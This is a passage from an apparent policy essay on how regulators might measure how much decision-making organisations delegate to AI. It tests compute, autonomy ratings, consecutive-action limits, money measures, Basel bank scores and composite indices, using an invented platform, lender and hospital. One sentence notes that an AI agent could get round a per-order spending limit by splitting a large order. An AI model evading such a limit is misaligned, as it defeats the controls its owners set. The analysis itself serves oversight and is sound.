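ECAR is meant to tighten, but it loosens as the leading system becomes more autonomous. If another company built an agent twice as autonomous as today's most autonomous one, Model X's rating would fall from 0.70 to 0.35, and the top of its range from 0.85 to 0.425. Its cautious ECAR would then be 3.2 × 10²⁵, and Model X would leave the strictest tier without having changed. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry. The authority could lower the threshold to compensate, but it would have to do so every time the leading system improved.

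The autonomy rating also has the same problem as numbered levels. Mehta suggests standard tables so that any trained assessor would choose the same figure, which would prevent companies from picking flattering figures. But the multiplication requires a system rated 0.70 to be twice as autonomous as one rated 0.35, and agreement among assessors wouldn't show that it is. ECAR doesn't count work either, so if the 400 researchers gave Model X ten times as many tasks, its score would change only if someone revised the reach figure.

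Mehta limits the scheme to systems that laboratories use internally for research, testing and production. Laboratories often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and product rules barely cover that use. Starting with internal systems also avoids regulating released products twice. But the scheme would not apply to the invented platform, lender or hospital. It has not been tried, and Mehta describes all the thresholds as illustrative.

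### Counting compute while AI runs

Osogami argues that limits on training compute fail for agents that get much of their ability from calculation while they run, for example by searching through many plans before acting. Regulators could also limit inference compute, but Osogami sees several problems with that. Researchers know less about how ability grows with inference compute than with training compute. Several people can run copies of the same agent without knowing about each other, which raises the chance that one copy finds a harmful shortcut. The end of a run is also hard to define, since one agent can store results that another picks up later. And if an agent keeps learning, its training and inference are hard to separate.

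For measuring delegation, a yearly total of compute would avoid the problem of deciding where a run ends, because it counts all runs, including those of parallel copies. Learning is a more serious problem. Suppose the hospital's AI compares hundreds of treatment plans for a common condition, then learns to produce the best one in a single step. Its compute per decision might fall a hundredfold even though it makes exactly the same decisions.

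Osogami would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person steps in. Agents could take *T* consecutive actions once there was enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carried very low risk. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, the maximum sequence length, and their evidence. The number of consecutive actions tracks delegation more closely than FLOP do, because it measures how long AI acts without a person and wouldn't change if chips got cheaper.

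The evidence would be hard to collect. With ten permitted actions there are a million different sequences of six, and 10²⁰ of twenty, so tests could cover only a tiny fraction. Developers would also propose what counts as an action, and could bundle ten steps into one. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, and long chains of planned actions seem the right thing to watch for those. But the lender's AI takes one action per loan, so even a limit of one action would not restrict any of its 140,000 decisions.

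### The hospital comes first

Multiplying each organisation's AI-alone decisions by its compute per decision gives a total for the year.

| | AI-alone decisions | FLOP per decision | FLOP a year | Share of compute | Share of value at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 98,000,000 | 10¹⁰ | 9.8 × 10¹⁷ | 16.4% | 3.1% |
| Lender | 140,000 | 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.002% | 88.9% |
| Hospital | 5,000 | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 83.6% | 7.9% |

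The hospital lets AI decide only 10% of its cases, the smallest share of the three, yet it accounts for more than four-fifths of the compute. The lender accounts for very little of it, though its AI-alone decisions put $2.8 billion at stake. Compute reflects how hard a question is for a machine, so a $20,000 loan that a short formula can settle adds almost nothing to the total.

If the lender bought a language model that used 10¹⁴ FLOP to read each application, its yearly total would rise a hundred-thousandfold to 1.4 × 10¹⁹, above the hospital's, even though it had delegated nothing new. A cap would also give the hospital an incentive to switch to a model that does a hundredth of the calculation. That would cut its measured exposure by 99%, but its patients would probably get worse decisions.

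Physical metering doesn't help much at this scale either. The rack in Epoch AI's model can do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ low-precision operations a second. At full speed, which it never quite reaches, it could make a year's AI-alone decisions for all three organisations in about eight seconds, and the lender's share in a fifth of a millisecond. Nvidia had sold about 27,000 racks' worth of these chips by the end of 2025. The lender could also run its program on an office computer that no chip supplier or cloud company would think to report. A regulator who monitored the largest data centres would see the training of new models and the running of huge numbers of agents, but could miss a country's credit decisions completely.

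### How a fixed cap loosens

Suppose a regulator nevertheless caps the hospital at its present 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a year. The number of decisions this allows is

decisions allowed = cap ÷ compute per decision

which is 5,000 today. If compute per decision falls fourfold a year, it drops from 10¹⁵ to 6.25 × 10¹³ FLOP in two years, and the same cap allows

5 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (6.25 × 10¹³) = 80,000

or 16 times as many. The hospital makes only 50,000 treatment decisions a year, so after about 20 months AI could make all of them without breaching the cap.

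To keep the limit at 5,000 decisions, the regulator would have to lower the cap as fast as compute per decision fell. One of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose is meant to track this kind of change by measuring how much less compute AI needs each year to reach a given level of performance. Most current estimates are of prices rather than compute, and they differ enormously.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Prices fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

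*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline using more than 21,000 posted prices. Adjusted for model quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points, or about 52%, a year over 2025 and 2026. Tracking the same models from month to month, as statistical agencies do with software, gives a fall of only about 10%. The price per completed task stopped falling because models that reason at length before answering increased token use faster than the price per token fell.

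| What the price is for | Yearly change |
|---|---|
| A fixed test score, by the cheapest route (Roodman and Bye) | Down 92% |
| Model use, adjusted for quality (Zhu) | Down 52% |
| The same models over time (Zhu) | Down 10% |
| A completed task (Zhu) | No longer falling |

A price reflects the seller's profit margin and the cost of chips as well as the amount of compute used. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance each year. Removing that effect from a 13-fold fall in price leaves a factor of about 9, which combines fewer operations per task, better use of each chip and thinner margins. Nobody has separated these cleanly. But Zhu's result on completed tasks suggests that the fourfold annual fall in the example need not happen. If hospitals used each improvement to run AI for longer on each patient, a fixed cap would get tighter.

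Choosing the wrong estimate would make the cap far too tight or far too loose. Suppose the regulator lowers the hospital's cap 13-fold a year, but compute per decision falls by only 52% a year. After two years, the cap would allow about 130 decisions instead of 5,000. If the regulator lowered the cap by 52% a year and compute per decision fell 13-fold, it would allow about 196,000. Even the 52% depends on which tests measure quality. Zhu found that leaving out tests that models may have seen in training barely changed the ranking of the models but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year.

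A cap on hardware would loosen too. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) combines chip sales with a new index of how well each chip runs agents. According to the November 2026 entry for this work in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* list, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. A country that had frozen its computing power at the start of the year could still have increased its delegation by that much.

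### Capacity to delegate

Across an economy, compute is a more useful unit because it puts an upper limit on how much work people could hand to AI. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from projected shipments of the fast memory that limits chip production. It estimates that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. At that scale, agents could work more hours than all US knowledge workers do today. The testing firm Artificial Analysis offers a related unit, "Agents per Megawatt". The firm replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at acceptable speed per megawatt of power it draws.

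These figures matter for gradual disempowerment because the number of people available to supervise AI grows slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The number of trained loan officers or doctors does not grow that fast. Little of the new capacity may be idle. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, though it called the comparison highly uncertain.

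However, AI chips can be busy with work other than making decisions. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories, and that some of it goes to recommending products, generating images and video, or biology research. A regulator would need a breakdown by use to know how much compute goes to making decisions.

Chan and colleagues propose such a breakdown for AI companies. Their Metric 12 divides a company's compute among training, evaluation, experiments, agents working for its own staff, and service to customers. If the company's own agents use a growing share of compute relative to customers, AI is probably doing more of the company's research. Suppose a company uses 10 units for its own agents and 40 for customers. If it uses 20 and 80 a year later, it has probably just grown, but if it uses 30 and 80, it has probably given more work to its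 own AI. Companies already track compute closely to control costs, so the metric should be fairly practical. But companies may classify jobs differently, efficiency gains can reduce a category's compute when the amount of work hasn't changed, and few companies will want rivals to see the figures.

Even a perfect breakdown of compute would not show whether the AI or a person made the final decision. The hospital's AI might use 10¹⁵ FLOP to recommend a new dose to a doctor, who checks it against the patient's history and refuses, or it might use the same amount to change the dose directly. The cloud company that supplied the chips would record the two cases identically.

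## Using money as the unit

Every organisation already counts money, and it works as a common unit for banks. A regulator could use it to measure four things about AI delegation: the revenue from processes that AI runs, the spending that AI commits without a person's approval, the wages people would earn for the tasks AI now does, and the assets AI controls. Only the last resembles a bank's exposure, which is the amount it could lose. Bank regulators also lack a direct measure of exposure in one area, so they use a proxy based on income.

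### How banks measure a risk with no exposure

A bank that lends 60 in mortgages can lose about 60 on them. A clerk who sends a payment to the wrong account, or a program that misprices trades for a week, can also cost the bank money, but its accounts don't show beforehand how much is at risk. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* calls this kind of risk operational risk, and defines it as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events.

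The earliest rule, the simplest method in the 2004 Basel II agreement, required a bank to hold capital for operational risk equal to 15% of its average annual gross income over three years, as bankregblog recounts in *Operational Risk Capital*. Income is easy to audit, and a bank that does more business has more chances to make mistakes. But a bank that handles many payments for low fees can make expensive mistakes on a small income. The Basel Committee warned in *Operational risk*, a chapter of guidance for supervisors, that gross income could understate the risk at banks with low margins. According to KPMG (2014), the committee also rejected the assumption that the risk rises in proportion to revenue.

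The Basel Committee's consultation paper *Operational risk* (2014) proposed a "business indicator" instead and called it "statistically superior". The committee had found that a bank's size significantly affected its risk, but its mix of business lines did not. It later stopped letting banks use their own models, which its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) criticised as complex and hard to compare.

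The business indicator adds up several items from a bank's accounts, each averaged over three years. The figures below are for an invented bank, in millions of euros.

| Item | The bank's figures | Amount counted |
|---|---|---|
| Interest earned minus interest paid, up to 2.25% of interest-earning assets | 1,900 − 900 = 1,000 (limit 1,125) | 1,000 |
| Dividends | 20 | 20 |
| Fees received or fees paid, whichever is larger | 700 received, 200 paid | 700 |
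| Other operating income or expenses, whichever is larger | 50 income, 80 expenses | 80 |
| Trading and other financial results, with a loss counted as positive | Loss of 200 | 200 |
| Business indicator | | 2,000 |

Counting the trading loss as positive means that a bad year doesn't lower the requirement, as it would have under the gross-income rule. The bank then takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of anything between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of the rest:

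1,000 × 12% + 1,000 × 15% = €270 million

Banks above €1 billion also adjust this figure for their own record. They multiply their average yearly operational losses over ten years by 15 and compare the result with the €270 million. At losses of €18 million a year the two are equal, and nothing changes. At €36 million a year, the multiplier is

ln(*e* − 1 + (540 ÷ 270)^0.8) = 1.24

and the requirement rises to €335 million, so doubling the losses adds only about a quarter. National supervisors may also switch this adjustment off. Finally, the bank multiplies its requirement by 12.5, the inverse of the 8% minimum for capital. This turns €270 million into €3,375 million of risk-weighted assets, which the regulator can add to weighted mortgages and company loans.

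In *Operational risk* (2014), the financial trade groups IIF, GFMA, ISDA and TCH objected mainly that the 2014 proposal would tie capital to a bank's income statement but not to how well it managed its risks. A bank that halved its error rate would need as much capital as before, and could reduce the requirement only by shrinking. The groups also objected that the proposal netted interest but added fees received to fees paid, which penalised businesses that rely on fees. The final rule counts only the larger of fees received and fees paid, as the groups had suggested.

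The groups wanted lower requirements for their members, but their main objection is sound. The ten-year loss record addresses it only slowly. GlobalCapital's *Just scrap operational risk* argues that nobody can really measure this risk. When regulators let banks model it, most produced similar figures, and actual losses were far larger.

The business indicator would not work as a measure of AI delegation, because it leaves out staff costs and fees for outsourced IT. If a bank dismissed all its loan officers and paid an AI company to make their decisions, its business indicator would stay the same. Its loss record might eventually change, since banks must log operational losses of €20,000 or more, and the listed examples include model errors. But if the AI refused a creditworthy applicant, the error would probably not appear in the log unless the applicant sued.

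### Revenue from processes that AI runs

Companies report their revenue, often by product or region, and auditors check it. But companies don't normally report how much of it came from decisions that AI made alone, so a regulator would have to estimate that.

The simplest rule is to multiply revenue by the share of decisions that AI makes alone. This gives $210 million for the invented lender (70% of $300 million) and $60 million for the hospital (10% of $600 million). The rule assumes that every decision brings in the same revenue, but a refused loan brings in none.

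Nobody pays the platform to remove posts, so an accountant could treat moderation as a cost, like office cleaning, and attribute no revenue to it. Another could argue that all the revenue depends on moderation, because advertisers would abandon a site full of spam and fraud. AI makes 98% of the removals, so the second accountant would attribute $392 million of the $400 million in revenue to AI. That moves the platform from last to first among the three organisations and raises their combined total from $270 million to $662 million. An audit of the platform's books would not settle which treatment is right, because both accountants start from the same $400 million.

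Economists might prefer to measure what each organisation would lose without its AI. On the low estimate used earlier, the lender could replace its AI with about 13 loan officers. If each cost $100,000 a year, the AI would be worth about $1.3 million a year to the lender, less than a hundredth of the $210 million.

The same difficulty arises in official statistics. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a software designer who pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The accounts credit $25 of value to the AI company and $75 to the designer. The $25 leaves out any gain in the designer's productivity from using the tool, which is included in the $75 and not shown separately. The US tables that trace products between industries have no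 category solely for AI, although they are detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of powered saw blade for woodworking.

Revenue can also fall as delegation grows. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) finds that more intensive use of AI goes with lower prices for buyers. If the lender passed on its savings by charging less interest, its AI-run revenue would shrink even though its AI still made the same 140,000 decisions.

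### Spending that AI commits

Measuring spending takes less guesswork, because each payment has an amount and a date, and a company's purchasing system usually records who approved it. But the approval records stay inside the company, and its bank can't tell whether a person or an AI decided to make a payment. A regulator would have to require firms to mark AI-approved payments. It would also need rules for long commitments, such as whether a three-year contract counts in full on the day an AI signs it.

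Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make more business decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, and consumers to rely on it for product recommendations. Only some of this would count as spending that AI commits without human approval. A steel order that a company's AI places without asking anyone would count, but a purchase of shoes that an AI recommends would not, because the shopper approves it.

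Suppose half of the lender's AI-alone decisions approve a loan, and each loan is for $20,000. AI then commits 70,000 × $20,000, or $1.4 billion a year. If the hospital's AI-alone treatments cost an average of $2,000, they commit $10 million. The platform's removals and the lender's refusals commit no money, so an AI that wrongly refused every applicant would score zero.

The measure can also overstate exposure. If a company's AI moves the same $10 million between two of the company's accounts every night, its transfers total $3.65 billion a year, though no more than $10 million is ever at stake. A regulator would have to exclude transfers within a company, and might struggle to exclude trades between companies that inflate the total in the same way.

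Spending is still the easiest of the four to control. Companies already limit what an employee may spend without a second signature, and they can limit an AI agent the same way, say to $5,000 per order. An agent could get around that by splitting a large order into small ones, so the company would also need a monthly limit, such as $100,000.

### Half the decisions, one per cent of the spending

Spending on AI is even easier to find, because AI companies send invoices, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose people make half of a company's million yearly decisions at $10 each, and AI makes the other half at $0.10 each. AI would then account for only about 1% of the company's spending on decisions, despite making half of them.

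| | Decisions | Cost per decision | Spending | Share of decisions | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500,000 | $10 | $5,000,000 | 50% | 99% |
| AI | 500,000 | $0.10 | $50,000 | 50% | 1% |

If *d* is AI's share of the decisions and a human decision costs *k* times as much as an AI one, then

AI's share of spending = *d* ÷ (*d* + *k*(1 − *d*))

With *k* at 100, AI could make 99% of the decisions and still account for slightly less than half of the spending, so capping AI at 50% of spending would hardly restrict the company. If people and AI made half a million decisions each and AI then became ten times cheaper, its share of spending would fall from 1% to 0.1%, even though it still made the same number of decisions.

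Prices also affect a measure that Chan and colleagues propose for AI companies. Metric 13, the capital share of AI research spending, is

compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

where total spending includes staff. Companies already keep these figures for budgets and taxes, so the metric should be easy to produce. Chan and colleagues expect the share to rise as AI takes over researchers' work, but warn that it could also rise because of larger training runs, changes in compute prices or plain waste.

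Suppose a company spends 60 on compute and 40 on staff, for a capital share of 60%. If the price of compute rises by 50%, the company spends 90 on the same amount and the share rises to 69%, though no more work has been automated. If the price instead halves and AI replaces a quarter of the staff, the company might spend 30 on its old computing work, 5 on the AI that replaced staff and 30 on the remaining staff. The share falls to 54%, even though AI does more of the research.

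Chan and colleagues also mention the network-adjusted capital share, a broader version that would measure how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. An ordinary capital share counts a chip as capital, even though people designed it, built the factory and run the power station. The broader version addresses the worry about gradual disempowerment more directly, because that worry depends on whether the economy still needs people, but it would require tracing wages through every supplier.

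### Pricing AI's work at human wages

One way to keep falling AI prices out of the measure is to value AI's work at what people would earn for doing it. In the example above, each half of the million decisions would then be worth $5 million, and AI's share would be 50% again. Governments publish wages by occupation, and employers know what they pay, but someone would have to estimate how long each task would take a person.

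The minutes per review in the running example give a minimum. With invented wages of $20 an hour for moderators, $40 for loan officers and $120 for doctors, the AI-alone work would cost:

| | Hours of human work | Hourly wage | Yearly wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 1,633,333 | $20 | $32.7 million |
| Lender | 23,333 | $40 | $933,000 |
| Hospital | 42 | $120 | $5,000 |

Even if a doctor needed half an hour to make each treatment decision from scratch, the hospital's figure would be only $300,000.

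Of the four money measures, this one best indicates how hard it would be to take the work back. The platform's $32.7 million would pay the roughly 900 moderators it would need. The measure is a much worse guide to potential harm. A loan decision counts as $6.67 of an officer's time and a removal as 33 cents of a moderator's, so the loan decision counts 20 times as much, although it has 20,000 times as much at stake. Price changes can also affect the measure. If competition from AI halved moderators' pay, the platform's figure would halve too, unless the regulator kept using the wages of a fixed year.

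Labour economists use similar arithmetic to estimate how much work AI *could* do. They also call this exposure, but unlike delegation exposure it includes work that nobody has handed to AI. The US Labor Department's O\*NET database lists the tasks in each occupation. Researchers judge which of those tasks AI could perform and weight them by wages.

Suppose a lender pays its loan officers $8 million a year. They spend half their time checking documents, 30% deciding on loans and 20% talking to applicants. If AI could do the first two, its wage-weighted exposure is 80% of $8 million, or $6.4 million. If the lender uses AI only to check documents, it has handed over work worth $4 million. A rival with identical staff and no AI also has an exposure of $6.4 million, but has handed over no work. Capping this kind of exposure would make little sense, because the exposure would rise at both lenders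 whenever a better model came out.

Figures on actual use are less speculative, but they vary widely. TechInformed reports that just over 21% of US businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Census Bureau survey. *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the American Action Forum, gives a figure of 69% from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries a few months earlier. The surveys cover different countries and types of respondents. Neither percentage shows how much work the businesses handed over, since a shop that drafts one advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as a lender that automates nearly every loan. A Brookings proposal for a "Generative AI Intensity Index", which would combine surveys with usage data from AI providers, could help measure this.

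### Assets under AI control

The closest equivalent to a bank's exposure is the value of the assets that AI can buy, sell or move without approval. This value is measured at one moment rather than added up over a year, so moving the same $10 million back and forth doesn't increase it. If AI controls $10 million and cannot borrow, it can lose at most $10 million.

A partial precedent exists in the United States, where investment advisers report to the Securities and Exchange Commission how much client money they manage with "discretion", meaning that they may trade without asking the client first. Their reports don't separate trades that people choose from trades that software chooses. A regulator could ask for that breakdown, but firms would have to estimate it wherever a manager and a program share the work. The regulator would also need to avoid counting money twice when one firm's AI invests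 in a fund that another firm's AI runs.

How much money an AI controls depends heavily on what "control" means. If the invented lender's borrowers repay their loans in full after three years, the outstanding loans approved by AI total 3 × $1.4 billion, or $4.2 billion. But if the AI can't sell those loans or demand the money back, it arguably controls none of that money.

| | Platform | Lender | Hospital |
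|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI-run processes | $0 or $392 million | $210 million | $60 million |
| Spending that AI commits | $0 | $1,400 million | $10 million |
| Wages for the work AI does | $33 million | $0.9 million | $0.005 million |
| Assets under AI control | $0 | $0 or $4,200 million | $0 |

Every figure in this table is in dollars, but adding up a column would be a mistake. The lender's $210 million is a year's income from loans, and some of those loans are also included in the $1,400 million and the $4,200 million. Money works as a common unit for banks because the rules also fix what every bank counts, and nobody has yet fixed what to count for AI delegation.

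### AI in the national accounts

A country that wanted to know AI's share of its economy would look to its national accounts, the statistics behind GDP. The US accounts have no line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for the 2025 edition of the international standard for such accounts (the System of National Accounts), classifies AI as a special type of software and encourages countries to report it separately.

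That line would show how much AI organisations own rather than how many assets AI controls. The IMF's *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts* values purchased AI at its market price and AI that a firm builds for itself at cost. If the lender bought its scoring program for $1 million, the accounts would value it the same whether it decided one loan or 140,000. The draft chapter also classifies AI inside a machine as equipment, so a driverless car would count as a vehicle.

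Collecting the data may be difficult too. Notes from a United Nations expert discussion list concerns about whether countries could supply data for a separate AI class, and Coyle and Poquiz say in *Making AI Count* that valuing AI investments, inputs and outputs is still a challenge. Meanwhile, an OECD working paper, *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), estimates AI investment in EU countries by attributing to AI part of their existing spending on skills, research, data, equipment and other intellectual property.

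The most ambitious estimate of AI's output comes from *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), which treats all US data centres and AI laboratories as an island that imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. For 2025, the paper adds about $110 billion of computing for research and training to $164 billion of AI services and subtracts $23 billion for power and labour, which gives about $251 billion, a little under 1% of US GDP.

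Korinek and McKelvey estimate most of these figures from the electricity that data centres use, not from sales in company accounts. They convert the electricity into chip-hours and price those at rental rates. They assume that half of the computing goes to running AI for users and half to research, and that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them. This method has the advantage of including free chatbots, which bring in no revenue. But 40% of the output before subtractions is research and training, which develop AI rather than use it.

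The growth rate depends almost entirely on whether it is corrected for falling prices. In dollars, this AI GDP grew by about 145% in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price per token falls 35-fold a year but answers become 2.2 times as long, so the price of a given quality of AI output falls roughly 16-fold, or 94%. Corrected for that fall, growth in 2025 was about 2,660%. At 2023 prices, the AI output of 2025 would have been worth $31 trillion, more than the US economy produced in 2023.

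Neither rate tracks delegation well. The dollar figure misses most of the extra work that cheaper AI makes possible. The corrected figure treats better benchmark scores as more output, even though Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that people may use an overpowered model for a simple task. Their 94% is close to Roodman and Bye's estimate of the yearly fall in prices, while Zhu's estimates are much lower.

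The error could also change direction. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that once AI competes directly with human workers across the economy, its price may fall more slowly or even rise. AI's share of GDP could then jump because each task costs more, even if people hand over no more tasks.

### Decisions that nobody sells

Courts, welfare offices and armies make some of the decisions people would least like to lose control of, but they don't sell those decisions. National accountants usually value such public services at their cost. This makes the problem of cheap AI worse, because replacing people with cheaper AI reduces the recorded output itself.

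Suppose a welfare office employs 100 caseworkers at $60,000 each to decide 100,000 claims a year. Its output, valued at cost, is $6 million. If it replaces 80 of them with an AI system that costs $200,000 a year and decides 80,000 of the claims, its recorded output falls to $1.4 million. The AI system then accounts for 14% of the cost, although it makes 80% of the decisions.

The total value of the benefits that AI approves would be a better measure, since the office records every payment. But that total would omit refusals, and a wrong refusal may leave a family unable to pay its rent. The office would also have to count the money that people asked for and did not get. That would work for claims with a known amount, but not for a decision to remove a child from its parents.

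Even a court's costs may not change when a judge delegates work to AI. She earns the same salary whether she writes her rulings or signs ones that AI drafted. An army's accounts show the cost of a drone and its operator's pay. Neither figure would change if the army let the drone choose its own targets while the operator watched.

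## Combining several measures into one score

Each measure so far captures one part of delegation exposure and misses others. A regulator who can't settle on one could combine several into a composite index, a single score made by rescaling the measures and averaging them with chosen weights.

Governments and international bodies publish many such scores. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a 2006 review that listed more than 160. The handbook recommends building a score in ten steps. The builder defines what the score should measure, chooses indicators, fills gaps in the data and checks which indicators rise and fall together. The builder then rescales the indicators, weights and adds them, and tests how far the result depends on those choices. Finally, the builder breaks the score back down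 into its parts, compares it with other statistics and presents it.

### Three rankings from the same figures

Suppose the regulator picks three indicators for the invented platform, lender and hospital: the number of AI-alone decisions, the value at stake in them, and the compute they use. Dividing each organisation's figure by the total for all three organisations removes the units and leaves shares. The platform's share of the value, for example, is $98 million ÷ $3,148 million, or 3.1%. With equal weights, its score is

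(99.9% + 3.1% + 16.4%) ÷ 3 = 39.8%

| | Share of number | Share of value | Share of compute | Score, equal weights | Score, half on value | Score, half on compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | 99.9% | 3.1% | 16.4% | **39.8%** | 30.6% | 33.9% |
| Lender | 0.1% | 88.9% | 0.002% | 29.7% | **44.5%** | 22.3% |
| Hospital | 0.005% | 7.9% | 83.6% | 30.5% | 24.9% | **43.8%** |

The platform scores highest if the regulator weights the measures equally. If the regulator puts half the weight on value and a quarter on each of the others, the lender scores highest. If it puts half on compute, the hospital does.

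Most composite indices use equal weights. The OECD warns that this can hide a lack of evidence, or a lack of agreement on better weights. It describes all weights as "essentially value judgements", including those derived from statistical methods. One alternative is to give each member of an expert panel a budget of points to divide among the indicators. A panel of bankers might well give half its points to value and so rank the lender first.

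A builder can test a ranking by trying many sets of weights. If every set of three weights that adds up to 100% is equally likely, the platform comes first in 42% of cases, the lender in 30% and the hospital in 28%. This ranking therefore depends heavily on the weights. A ranking that held for almost any weights would be useful even if nobody agreed on the right ones.

The score also depends on which indicators are included. If the regulator adds the wages people would earn for the work AI does, the platform's equal-weight score rises from 39.8% to 54.1%. The platform accounts for 97% of those wages, largely because it makes nearly all the decisions, so the new indicator largely repeats the decision count. The OECD calls this double counting. A common remedy is to give less weight to indicators that move together, but two indicators can be closely correlated and still measure different things.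 In one index of e-business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, and the OECD leaves open whether to treat them as duplicates. It is similarly unclear whether to treat the wage figure as a duplicate, since it also indicates how hard it would be to take the work back.

### When one figure hides another

A weighted average lets a high figure on one indicator make up for a low figure on another. The OECD illustrates its methods with the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations score built from eight indicators. Finland and Japan have similar overall scores, 74 and 70. But when the indicators are rescaled from 0 to 100, Finland scores 19 on patents and 86 on internet use, while Japan scores 100 and 21, so a minister in either country would learn more from the separate figures.

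Multiplying the indicators instead of adding them makes it harder for a high figure to offset a low one. This suits an index of achievement, where neglecting one area should lower a country's score a lot, but it would be a bad choice for exposure, where the high figures are the worrying ones. The geometric mean of the lender's three shares (their product, raised to the power of one third) is only 0.3%, against 17.2% for the platform and 1.5% for the hospital. The lender scores so low because its AI needs very little compute, although that AI decides $2.8 billion of loans.

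The regulator could try to avoid these trade-offs by comparing the organisations in pairs and counting which one leads on more indicators. The platform leads the lender on number and compute. The lender leads the hospital on number and value. But the hospital leads the platform on value and compute, so the comparisons don't produce an overall ranking. The French mathematician Condorcet found in the eighteenth century that majority votes can produce the same kind of cycle.

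### How regulators score the biggest banks

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* describes the composite score that regulators use to decide which banks need extra capital because their failure would hurt the world economy. The score reflects how much damage a failure would do, not how likely it is. It gives 20% each to size, cross-border activity, links with other financial firms, complexity, and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. These five categories are made up of thirteen indicators. To score a bank on each indicator, the committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a large sample of banks and multiplies by 10,000.

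At the end of 2024 the sample's exposures came to €112,282 billion, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, a page of current figures. An invented bank with exposures of €2,246 billion has 2% of that, so it scores 200 for size. Suppose it also scores 150 for cross-border activity, 200 for links, 300 for complexity, and 800 for services that are hard to replace. The plain average is 330. However, the committee limits the last category to 500 points, so the bank's score is

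(200 + 150 + 200 + 300 + 500) ÷ 5 = 270

A bank joins the list at 130 points and moves up a group with every further 100 points. The invented bank, with 270 points, is in the second group and needs extra common equity of 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. With 330 points, it would be in the third group and need 2%.

The committee introduced the 500-point limit after finding in 2013 that this category affected scores more than it had intended, even though every category had the same weight. A few banks dominate payments and the safekeeping of securities, so their shares of those totals are very large.

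The Financial Stability Board published the latest list on November 25, 2026. It contains the same 29 banks as in 2025, with JPMorgan Chase alone in the fourth group and no bank in the fifth, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). BNP Paribas moved up to the third group and Japan's MUFG moved down to the first. The complexity indicators changed scores the most.

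All thirteen indicators are amounts in euros, but the committee does not simply add them because payments would outweigh almost everything else. The sample's payments for 2024 came to about €3,449 trillion, while its "Level 3" assets, which are hard to value because they have no market price, came to less than €1 trillion. Converting each amount into a share solves this problem. Supervisors then agreed on the 20% weights by convention. This is tolerable partly because all five categories are relevant to the same question, and partly because the score only sorts banks into broad groups. Supervisors can also override the score in exceptional cases if they have well-documented evidence.

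Banks have learned to game the score by trimming the relevant figures shortly before the reporting date. The Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against this "window dressing" in October, along with a consultation on the whole method.

For AI delegation, a score built from shares has a more basic defect, because it measures each organisation only relative to the others. Between the ends of 2013 and 2024, the sample's total exposures grew by 69%, partly because the sample and the accounting changed. A bank that grew at the same pace would have had the same size score throughout. The scores of the three invented organisations always add up to 100%, so if all three doubled their AI-alone decisions, with the same value and compute per decision, no score would change. If only the hospital doubled its compute, the platform's equal-weight score would fall from 39.8% to 37.3% without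 any change at the platform.

A regulator could use a score like this to decide whom to watch most closely, but not to cap the total. Dividing by a fixed total, such as the figures for one base year, would let all the scores rise together, but the regulator would still face the same argument over weights.

### Carbon dioxide equivalents

Climate policy has conversion rates that depend much less on convention. Countries report methane, nitrous oxide and other greenhouse gases in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The rate for each gas is its global warming potential:

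global warming potential = heat trapped by 1 tonne of the gas ÷ heat trapped by 1 tonne of carbon dioxide

Both halves of the fraction cover the same number of years, and somebody has to choose that number. The Sixth Assessment Report (2021) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives these rates for methane from fossil fuels:

| Period | One tonne of methane counts as |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 82.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide |
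| 100 years | 29.8 tonnes |
| 500 years | 10 tonnes |

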